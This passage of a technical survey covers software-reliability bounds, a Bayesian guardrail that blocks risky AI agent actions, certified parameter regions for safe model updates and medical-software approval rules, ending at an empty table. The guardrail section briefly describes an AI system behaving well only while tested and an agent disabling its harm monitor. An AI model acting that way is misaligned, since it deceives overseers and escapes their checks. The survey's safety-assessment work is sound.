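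Even a slight doubt that the tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure probability. In one example with 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% upper bound is 0.000047 if the tests are certainly independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. A prior chance that the software is faultless prevents this, but confidence still levels off below 100%. With a 70% prior chance of faultlessness and a 5% chance of positive correlation, for example, it can't exceed about 93%.

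A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the tests don't all pass or fail together. If the assessor initially had only a weak belief that the tests were correlated, enough further successes can then bring confidence close to certainty. But each additional failure greatly increases the number of successes needed.

### Are the bounds too pessimistic to use?

Littlewood and colleagues compared their method with the frequentist test. In the Beta(0.9, 900) example with c = 0.9, an assessor needs 100,000 tests without a failure to reach an expected failure probability of 0.000114. A frequentist could claim the same figure as a 99% upper bound after 40,394 such tests. If c is 1, 100,000 tests give an expected failure probability of 0.0000263, and the frequentist would need about 175,000 to claim that figure. So in this example, the old version's record reduces the testing needed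 only if the assessor is almost certain that the new version is no worse.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much extra testing is needed when an assessor's beliefs are vague. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and gives each interval a probability, without specifying how that probability is spread within the interval. The least favourable prior then puts each interval's probability at a single point. They found a general solution for these points, for any number of intervals and observed failures, when the assessor is asking whether the software will handle its next m demands correctly.

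In one comparison, an assessor with an ordinary uniform prior needs 4,602 clean tests to claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. An assessor who divides the same prior into three intervals, at failure probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001, and states only the total probability in each, needs 46,861. Nearly all the probability lies above 0.0001, and the least favourable prior concentrates that part at about 0.00024. Software with that failure probability could pass many tests but would still fail too often to support the claim. Dividing the range more finely brings the result closer to the ordinary Bayesian one, so an assessor with evidence for more detailed beliefs can reduce the pessimism by stating them.

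The least favourable prior also depends on the question and the data. A prior that gives the worst answer about the next 46 demands may not give the worst answer about the failure rate, so a regulator could not require everyone to use one cautious prior.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even a bound too pessimistic to justify approval can expose an overconfident claim. Suppose a developer uses another model to claim a failure probability of 0.0001 after 1,000 clean tests. To support that figure, an assessor with the beliefs in the main example would have to be about 87% sure that the old version was faultless. The assessor can then ask the developer for evidence that it was.

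Another way to make the bounds useful is to start with a smaller claim. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), consider a new type of aircraft that has made about 1,000 test flights and may make hundreds of millions of flights in its lifetime. The test flights can't support a claim about the whole lifetime, but they may support a claim about a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

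Each software update weakens that chain of evidence. If every update has a 10% chance of being worse than the version before, and the assessor doesn't know how those chances are related, they can add up. After ten updates, the assessor can't guarantee any probability above zero that no update made the software worse.

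## Bounding harm by the worst theory that remains plausible

The last section's method takes the worst answer over a set of priors. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single prior and takes the worst answer over the theories that remain plausible given the data. The paper proposes this as a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before an AI system takes it and blocks the action if the chance of harm may be too high.

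In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio prefers a guardrail to testing alone because it assesses the actual action in its context. Tests before deployment are spot checks, real use may differ from the test conditions, and a capable system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

### How an average can hide the danger

A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, including the probability that each possible action causes harm. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm amounts to a vote, and the correct member may be outvoted. The highest estimate, however, is always at least as high as the correct one.

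In practice, theories fit the data unequally, so their posterior weights differ. Suppose an AI agent tries to restart a server, the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| B | 0.0294 | 0.01 | 0.00029 |
| C | 0.0006 | 0.9 | 0.00054 |

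The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.18%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the restart, even though the restart has a 90% chance of causing harm if C is true.

A Bayesian can defend the average because, if the weights are calibrated, C is true in only six of every 10,000 such cases, and harm would follow in 0.18% of them all. But calibration depends on the prior, and C's weight may be this low because its prior was too low.

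### Why the true theory stays in the set

An agent's observations depend on one another, because each action affects what the agent sees next. The main theorem allows any such dependence. Let P(i\*) be the true theory's prior weight and P(i\* | Z) its weight after the observations Z so far. When the next observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse weight, 1 / P(i\* | Z), by

[Σ P(j | Z) × P_j(z)] / P_i\*(z),

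where the sum runs over all theories j, and P_j(z) is the probability that theory j gives to z. The observation really comes from the true theory, so to find the average of this factor we multiply it by P_i\*(z) and add up over the possible values of z. The denominator cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most one. The inverse weight therefore never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, which also limited the gambler's capital in the second section, it has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

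P(i\* | Z) ≥ δ × P(i\*), at every time.

If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01 and δ is 5%, the floor is 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues show that no higher floor would hold in general. In their example, the first observation has probability δ of cutting the true theory's weight almost to the floor, and no later observation can restore it.

To define the plausible set, they rank the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The n-th theory is in the set if

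P(n | Z) ≥ α × [P(1 | Z) + P(2 | Z) + … + P(n | Z)].

A theory therefore needs at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bracket is never more than one, so every theory with a weight of at least α qualifies. If α is below δ × P(i\*), the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory in the set.

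In the server example, a developer who assumes that the true theory started with a weight of at least 0.01 can set α to 0.00049. Theory C, at 0.0006, is still in the set, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the restart. The data have not clearly ruled out C, even though its posterior probability is only 0.06%. If C is true and started at 0.01, its weight could fall this low in up to 6% of possible histories.

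The method uses all three definitions of safety. A Bayesian posterior ranks the theories, the worst case over the plausible ones gives the bound, and δ is a frequentist error level. Whichever theory is true, if its prior weight was above α/δ, the chance that the bound ever fails is at most δ. The prior only has to give the true theory enough weight, whereas a posterior guarantee would require it to match how often each theory is true. The same δ covers every action the agent will ever propose, so repeated checks don't increase the total chance of error.

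Bengio and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. This bound is the largest product of a theory's weight and the chance of harm under that theory, divided by δ × P(i\*). In the example it equals 0.00097 / 0.0005 = 1.94, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

A simpler rule works when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm, and uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory will almost surely have the most weight. The chosen theory then has no more weight than the true one, so it can have the largest product only if its chance of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. This rule doesn't require α or δ, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough.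 In the server example, the guardrail would choose theory A and allow the restart.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. Individual rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of one. The machine explodes, ending the episode, if a reward exceeds a limit set at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

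Each episode lasted at most 25 actions, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes. The comparison included a guardrail that used the posterior average and a "cheating" guardrail that had access to the true list.

With α close to zero, the plausible-set guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better on both measures and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the plausible-set rule with a low α.

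The theorem doesn't cover those intermediate settings. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 5% error level requires α to be below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. In a separate test, the bound at larger values of α held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

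The experiment also favours the average, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the agent's own prior. It therefore doesn't show what happens when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, which is where the cautious rule should help most.

### When the true theory is missing

The theorem requires the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers. Otherwise, every theory in the set might underestimate the harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an online forum, argues that checking this condition means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The objection is serious for an agent that acts in the open world, but less so for one that plays a slot machine with known rules. The bound can still hold when the true theory is missing, if another plausible theory happens to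 give an equally high chance of harm, but the theorem gives no probability for that.

Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the weight instead gathers on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the observations best. But a theory can predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. The weight also may not settle on one theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The weight then swings between them forever, and each theory's weight repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. If only one theory predicted harm from an action, the guardrail would keep switching between blocking the action and allowing it.

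One response is to consider a very broad class of theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still assume that their class contains a correct theory, but it includes causal models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. They argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way.

A broad class of theories leaves less prior weight for the true one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research programme, describes a prior that gives each theory exponentially less weight the more bits are needed to state it. If each bit halves the weight, a true theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, starts at roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With δ at 5%, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

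Even then, theories that keep making bad predictions would soon drop out, because their weight also falls exponentially. Theories that match the truth on everything so far and differ only about the proposed action are harder to exclude. Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to add "and this action will be a disaster" to the true theory. The new theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight, and no past observation can reduce that fraction. It would stay in the set, and the guardrail would block the action. The same could happen with every new action. Bengio and colleagues listed this kind of overcaution among their open problems in 2024, and suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

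Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, even in a small class, so the developer has to guess a value for α. With α at 0.0005, the bound fails at most 5% of the time if the prior weight is 0.01, and at most 50% of the time if it is 0.001. If the weight is 0.0005 or less, there is no guarantee.

### Defining harm and computing the posterior

Each theory has to assign a probability to harm, which the theorem treats as a yes-or-no event. How to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into such an event is another open problem. Bengio suggests keeping several interpretations of the rule and giving each a probability. In the 2026 paper, the designers choose the event. The paper says that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that the definition it uses doesn't have to be perfect.

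The record of harm can also be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records it. While the monitor works, the two make identical predictions, so data can't settle which one the guardrail should use. If the agent disables the monitor, the data will favour the second theory. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set until then. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. A guardrail that averaged over the theories might allow the attempt if the first theory had little weight.

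There were only 1,024 theories about the slot machine, so the computer could calculate the posterior exactly. In realistic problems, a neural network would have to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The set depends on theories with very little weight, which are easy to miss. For example, 1,000 draws from the posterior have a 61% chance of missing a theory with a weight of 0.0005. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 5,990 draws.

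Bengio replies that more computation brings the estimates closer to the true posterior without requiring more data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a search can still miss good theories, and proposes including all existing scientific theories as candidates. It also recommends putting confidence intervals around the estimated chance of harm and using a stricter threshold when the intervals are wide. Even with these measures, the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, which is another problem from the 2024 list.

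The later work relies less on the most alarming theory. The 2025 paper argues for averaging over theories to avoid committing to a single explanation, although its short-term plan still includes bounds over worst-case scenarios. In the 2026 design, the guardrail withholds an output if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. The predictor approximates the posterior average, so caution must come from the threshold and a margin for approximation error. In the server example, theory C would add only 0.054 percentage points to the estimated chance of harm. The new design is easier to compute and less likely to block everything, but it loses the earlier protection for cases where the true theory has very little weight.

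### Approving a whole update

A guardrail assesses one action in a known situation, while a reviewer has to judge everything the candidate will do after deployment. The 2024 bound can cover the reviewer's decision if deploying the candidate counts as the action and harm is defined as the candidate breaking its safety limit in use. The reviewer would then approve the candidate only if the probability of harm were low enough under every plausible theory. But each theory would have to predict which situations the candidate will face and how it will behave in them. Data from the current version may not distinguish between theories that make different predictions about the candidate's new behaviour, so the reviewer would probably need trials of the candidate as well.

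A developer can also deploy the candidate behind a guardrail and limit the total risk, since small risks add up quickly. In the slot-machine experiment, even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions cause an explosion 93% of the time. If the guardrail allows N actions, each with a bound of at most c, the chance of any harm is at most δ + Nc. With 10,000 actions and δ at 1%, keeping the total below 5% would require c to be below 0.0004%. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a developer must check or assume a separate limit for the whole deployment. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the outputs, but leave the details to future work.

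The 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues concerns whole systems. It defines a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the probability of harm too much, compared with never answering. The probability that training produces such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and their training method doesn't reward a predictor for its effects on the world. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that a claimed value is too low by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The theorem also uses the posterior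 to define danger, so it gives no protection against harms that the posterior underestimates.

If an update changes only the agent, a single error level δ can cover all the agent's later versions, provided that the guardrail's class of theories includes one that correctly describes what happens under each version. If an update gives the guardrail a new prior or a new class of theories, the old guarantee no longer applies, and the new guardrail needs its own δ.

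## Certifying a whole region of parameter changes in advance

The methods so far assess one candidate at a time or, for a guardrail, one action at a time. A developer who retrains a model every week would have to repeat the assessment every week. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do most of the assessment in advance. The method calculates a region around the current model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, in which every model meets the safety limit. The developer can then adopt any update that stays inside the region, whatever data or training method produced it. This is a worst-case guarantee, but its uncertainty set contains possible updates instead of possible environments.

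Testing the current version's answers can't provide such a guarantee. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two neural networks can give the same answer to every input, yet one may give a forbidden answer after a single training step on harmless data. The networks' parameters differ, so the same training step affects them differently.

### Safe updates and invariant regions

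Let φ(w, x, y) be the score of a model with parameters w on an input x whose correct answer is y, where lower scores are better. For a classifier, the score can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let R(w) be the average score over the inputs of the task the model already performs, and let L be the safety limit, as before.

An *update mechanism* M takes the current parameters and a new dataset D′ and produces a change, M(w, D′). It is safe if

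R(w + M(w, D′)) ≤ L, for every dataset D′.

The condition holds even if an attacker chooses the data. It doesn't require the model to learn anything, so a mechanism that never changes a safe model satisfies it.

To allow real changes, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a *locally invariant domain*. This is a connected region T of parameter values that contains w and in which

R(w′) ≤ L, for every w′ in T.

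A developer can make any training method safe by moving its result to the nearest point in the certified region T, a step called *projection*. The best model in a region does at least as well on the new task as the best model in any smaller region inside it, so the goal is to find the largest region that can be certified. Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so the search is mostly limited to boxes, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit.

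### A model with two parameters

Suppose a classifier labels an input x positive if ax + b is above zero, and negative otherwise. The current version has a = 1 and b = 0. It correctly labels the test inputs 1 and 2 positive and −1 and −2 negative. The safety limit is an error rate of 25%, or one mistake on these four inputs.

The developer wants to allow changes of up to α in a and up to β in b, in either direction. For the input 1, the lowest possible result is (1 − α) − β, so the answer stays correct throughout the box if α + β is below 1. The input −1 gives the same condition, and the other two inputs give weaker ones. The largest box therefore has α and β just under 0.5. With both at 0.49, a can range from 0.51 to 1.49 and b from −0.49 to 0.49.

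Training on new data would now set a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, which would misclassify both negative inputs. Projection moves each parameter to the nearest value within its limits, giving a = 0.51 and b = 0.49, and all four answers are correct again. In practice, the developer projects after every training step to search for a good model within the box.

The calculation can reject a safe box. If α and β are both 0.6, some models in the box misclassify 1 and others misclassify −1, but none misclassifies both. Misclassifying 1 requires b ≤ −a, misclassifying −1 requires b ≥ a, and both can't hold because a is always positive. The true worst case is therefore one mistake in four, which is within the limit. But the calculation finds the worst parameters separately for each input, so it counts two mistakes.

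### Bounding a network and enlarging the box

A neural network repeats this kind of calculation in layers. *Interval bound propagation* carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. To add two intervals, it adds their lower limits and their upper limits. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. Between layers, networks usually apply a function that never decreases, so the method can apply it to each limit. If the lower limit on the output for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, no model in the box gets that example wrong. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

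To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

size(T) + λ × (L − E(T)),

where E(T) is the average worst-case score over the test examples and λ is a penalty. Their *primal-dual* algorithm alternates between two steps. It adjusts the box to increase this expression, then raises λ if E(T) is above L and lowers it, though never below zero, if E(T) is below L. The box grows while the penalty is small and shrinks when the penalty becomes large. An error count changes in jumps, which gives the algorithm no direction to follow, so it uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A final check uses the actual error count.

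The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task had appeared early. The later growth seems to have been in parameters that hardly affect the output. In the two-parameter example, a box with α = 0.9 and β = 0.09 has a third of the area of the one above, but it is better if the new task requires a to fall to 0.2. The algorithm therefore saves boxes along the way, and the developer projects the proposed update onto whichever box is closest to it or works best on the new data.

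### Why the room for updates shrinks

Once the model has learned a second task, the next update has to preserve both. The developer calculates a box for the second task and keeps only its intersection with the first box. Every model in the intersection meets both limits, but the intersection can only shrink as tasks are added.

In the example, the model is now at a corner of the first box. If the second task's box extends 0.2 in each direction, then within the intersection a can range from 0.51 to 0.71 and b from 0.29 to 0.49. The intersection covers a quarter of the new box and 4% of the first one. From then on, a can't fall below 0.51 and b can't rise above 0.49, even if later data favour those changes.

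A developer who has kept some data from the earlier tasks can avoid the intersection by calculating a new box around the current model for all the tasks together. The parameters can then change in every direction again, if the current model meets the limits by a margin.

### Confidence in the certificate

R(w) is an average over all the inputs the task might produce, but the developer has only a sample of N. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer certify the box with confidence 1 − δ when

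E(T) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)) ≤ L.

With δ at 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples, 3.9 for 1,000 and 8.7 for 200.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state the confidence for a single updated model. The same confidence holds for the whole box if the developer applies the inequality to the worst-case scores, as here, because a fixed box has only one worst-case score per example. The guarantee is frequentist, and one δ covers any number of updates within the box. Each new task still needs its own certificate, so the total chance of error can reach kδ after k tasks.

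This argument requires the developer to fix the box before seeing the examples that certify it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for data held out from training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and to calculate the region. A box that only just meets the limit on those examples may exceed it on new ones. Choosing among saved boxes also requires a larger margin. Their CIFAR-10 settings save a box every two steps for 200 steps, which gives 100 boxes. If those boxes share a δ of 5%, the margin for 1,000 examples rises from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

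Certified boxes can also give a lower bound on the probability that a network is safe when its parameters have a posterior distribution, as Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) showed in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. If every network in a box is safe, the posterior probability of safety is at least the posterior probability of the box, and adding separate safe boxes raises this bound. A single box has to be very wide to hold most of the probability. With a million independent, normally distributed parameters, it would have to extend 5.3 standard deviations either side of each parameter's mean to hold 90%. Wicker and colleagues still obtained useful bounds for some networks with millions of parameters.

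### Certified and observed accuracy

The main comparison is with InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. It starts with a large box and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network was 95.3% accurate after its first task, so a fraction of 95% guaranteed at least 90.5% accuracy on that task from then on. With a fraction of 5%, the guarantee was below 5%, yet accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. The guarantees applied only to the training data, with no margin for sampling error.

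Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they divided into five tasks of two digits each. Their network had two convolutional layers with eight channels each, followed by one dense layer. They averaged the results over 100 runs and compared their method with uncertified methods that discourage forgetting.

When the network was told which pair a digit came from, all the methods designed to prevent forgetting kept their accuracy. When it had to classify digits from any pair as odd or even, the certified method was about as accurate overall as the others and retained the first task better. In the hardest version, where the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, every method lost accuracy as tasks accumulated, and the certified one remained competitive. Keeping 15,000 old examples improved its results considerably.

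InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed, leaving little room for learning, although Wołczyk and colleagues had found that InterContiNet could still learn at the end of a series of 20 tasks. Calculating a region took 12.9 seconds with the new method and 51.8 seconds with InterContiNet.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the first task and afterwards changed only the classifier on top of it, so the certificate covers only changes to that classifier. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, their method was consistently more accurate than the uncertified methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved.

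The language-model experiments also certified only a small part of the system. The researchers took *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, from several companies' models and trained a single linear layer on them to detect hate speech in one dataset. They certified a region for that layer, then updated it on five other datasets. They did the same with a classifier that judged whether English reviews were positive, neutral or negative, then updated it for other languages.

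The certified minimum accuracy on the original task was lower than the observed accuracy but often still substantial. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than without the restriction. It was often close to that of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an uncertified method that penalises changes to important parameters. A single linear layer is the easiest network to certify, because interval bounds on each of its outputs are exact.

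### Regions too small to learn in

The guarantee makes new tasks harder to learn, most clearly in a smaller experiment on the hardest version of MNIST. With an ordinary certified region, the network was only 20% accurate on its second task. When the researchers used a sample of that task's data to choose which 17.5% of the parameters could change, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such a sample, their best result was 39%. Results varied widely between runs, but knowing something about the next update clearly helped. A developer responding to an unexpected fault would not have that information.

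Deeper networks are harder to certify. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, changing every weight by up to 10% can move the output to anywhere from 0.35 to 2.6 times its original value. In wider networks, interval bounds also combine worst cases that can't happen together. Changes to early layers pass through all the later ones, so the certified box may allow almost no change to the early layers. Wicker and colleagues found that linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but linear bounds take longer to compute. Neither the hate-speech nor the multilingual experiment certified any change inside a language model.

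### What the score leaves out

The method needs a score that has a known minimum and maximum and can be computed for each example. Accuracy on labelled comments qualifies. "Never helps with a dangerous request" is much harder to express as a score, because someone would have to define which possible answers count as help. The interval bounds would also have to cover every word the model might generate.

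A certified average can hide failures in a small group of users, as in the first section's example, unless the developer certifies each group separately. It also covers only the old task, so an update inside the certified region could still cause harm on the new task or on inputs unlike the old ones.

If the possible situations are few enough to list, the developer can avoid averages and sampling. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) do this in *SafeAdapt* for policies that move around small grids. They list every state in which some action could lead immediately to danger, and certify a region of parameters for which the policy chooses a safe action in every one of those states. Suppose a state has m safe actions and the policy gives them a total probability above m/(m + 1). The most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have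 a probability below 1/(m + 1). A policy that always takes its most probable action will therefore choose a safe one.

They tested this on a 4 × 4 frozen lake by retraining policies after moving the holes. On the original lake, the retrained policies avoided the holes in 10% of runs when retrained without restrictions, 60% with EWC, and 100% when kept within the region. Policies from all three methods always reached the goal on the new lake. On an 8 × 8 lake, keeping policies within the region slightly reduced performance on the new task. The guarantee depends on a correct list of dangerous actions, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the region contains a policy that can reach the goal.

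### Checking an update without seeing the model

A company could publish a certified region and let customers adapt its model within it. Anyone with access to the new parameters could check that each parameter lies within its limits. If a customer keeps the parameters secret, a reviewer needs another kind of evidence.

In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) developed a way to prove cryptographically, without revealing the parameters, that an update stays within a declared limit. The limit can apply to the update's overall size, the number of parameters changed, or the update's rank, which measures how complex the pattern of changes is. None of these limits sets a separate range for each parameter, as a box does. A limit on overall size guarantees that the update stays inside a box only if the limit is no larger than the distance to the box's nearest side, which is almost zero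 if any parameter is nearly frozen. Shang and colleagues add that their proofs don't show that the updated model behaves well, so a reviewer would still need a safety certificate for the permitted region.

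## Medical software that declines through a series of approvals

A certified region covers any number of updates, but only for models simple enough to certify. Makers of medical software usually test each update separately, and the software can get worse over a long series of updates even if every test is sound. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how this happens. They started from a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposal to let a company agree on an update procedure with the agency and then deploy any update that passed it. The proposal did not specify a procedure, so they designed and simulated several.

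A series of approvals can go wrong in two ways. First, errors accumulate. If a developer submits twenty unsafe candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Second, the standard can fall even if no test is wrong. Suppose the rule lets each update be up to 0.01 less accurate than the version before it. If ten updates in a row each lose the full 0.01, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and all ten approvals are correct under the rule. Statisticians call this decline *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where it can occur if each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software because developers can update it quickly and design each update around the results so far.

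Stricter tests reduce the first problem. They do nothing about the second, which would remain even with unlimited test data.

### Non-inferiority with several measures

The allowance of 0.01 is a *non-inferiority margin*. If m measures performance, with higher values better, and ε is the margin, a candidate is non-inferior to a reference version when

m(candidate) ≥ m(reference) − ε.

To show this, the developer needs a lower confidence bound of at least −ε on the difference m(candidate) − m(reference). A small test gives a wide interval, so the candidate fails.

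A rule based on significant differences has the opposite effect, because such differences are rarely detected in small tests. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change only if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. If each version were tested on 100 patients, a fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84 would not be significant.

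Regulators allow a margin because medical software is usually judged on several measures, and a useful update may lose a little on one of them. Two common measures are *sensitivity*, the share of people with a condition whom the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Feng and colleagues call an update *acceptable* if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in its manufacturer's evaluation. With margins of two percentage points, an update with 86% sensitivity and 92% specificity would be acceptable, but one with 90% sensitivity and 86% specificity would not.

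If there is only one measure, an acceptable update has to be better than its reference, so bio-creep can't occur without false approvals. With two measures, it can. In this example, the margins are 0.05 and the developer improves one measure at the expense of the other, alternating between them:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| Second | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
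| Third | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| Fourth | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| Fifth | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before it because it loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other. But the third version is worse than the first on both measures, and the fifth is worse still.

### The first version or the latest

Feng and colleagues compared two simple rules, each with a 5% error level per test. *Reset* compares a candidate with the latest approved version, so it allows the decline shown in the table. *Baseline* compares every candidate with the first approved version, so it would reject the third version.

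A manufacturer could defend Baseline by pointing out that the law only required the original software to do better than care without it. But Baseline doesn't protect later improvements. If the software has improved from 0.70 to 0.80 on both measures, Baseline would still accept a candidate that scores 0.71. Neither rule adjusts for the number of candidates.

The two policies that Feng and colleagues propose compare a candidate with *every* version approved so far. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any of those versions. Bio-creep then involves bad approvals, so limiting bad approvals also limits bio-creep.

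### Two error rates for a series

The *Bad Approval Count* is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of the most recent W time points, which could be months. The probability of at least one bad approval can't exceed this expected number, so a limit of 0.2 also keeps that probability at or below 20%. The policy that controls the count works as follows, with δ as the total error budget:

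1. The developer submits a candidate and can't change it afterwards. Only data collected after that date count towards its test.
2. The policy gives the candidate its own error level, chosen so that the levels of all candidates in the window add up to at most δ.
3. As data arrive, the policy compares the candidate with the approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. It can repeat this until a deadline, spreading the candidate's error level over the repeats.
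4. A candidate that passes every comparison, including those with versions approved while it waited, replaces the current version.
5. When a candidate leaves the window, its error level returns to the budget.

The policy doesn't have to divide a candidate's error level among the comparisons. If a candidate is unacceptable compared with some of the approved versions, it has to pass the comparison with the oldest of those versions to be approved, and the chance of passing is at most the candidate's error level. These chances add up to at most δ over the window.

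In the simulations, δ was 0.2 and W was 15. If the developer submits one candidate at each time point and the candidates share the budget equally, each gets an error level of slightly more than 1%, compared with 5% under the simple rules.

The budget renews as the window moves, so the policy could make two bad approvals on average over 150 time points. With an unlimited window, the budget would never renew, and later candidates would need increasingly strong evidence. This problem matters even more for agents that propose their own updates.

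The second policy allows more errors if the software has demonstrably improved. It gives the title of *benchmark* to an approved version that it has found to be at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. The *Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios* are then

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks)

and

expected bad benchmarks / (1 + expected new benchmarks),

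both calculated over the window. A benchmark is bad if it isn't really an improvement on the one before. The policy runs separate tests for approvals and benchmarks, with a budget for each, and every new benchmark adds to both budgets. With δ at 0.2 and three new benchmarks in the window, the allowance rises from 0.2 to 0.8 bad approvals. If approvals earned budget in the same way, a developer could collect it by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable to each other.

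Feng and colleagues recommend the ratios when the aim is to improve on average and occasional drops in performance are tolerable. Patients who rely on the software during a drop might prefer the stricter count.

### What the rules approved in simulation

Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as having a condition or not, with margins of 0.05 on sensitivity and specificity, and ran each scenario 50 times. In the first scenario, the developer submitted candidates over 200 time points, each 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, as in the example above.

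| Rule | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity | Most bad approvals expected in a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
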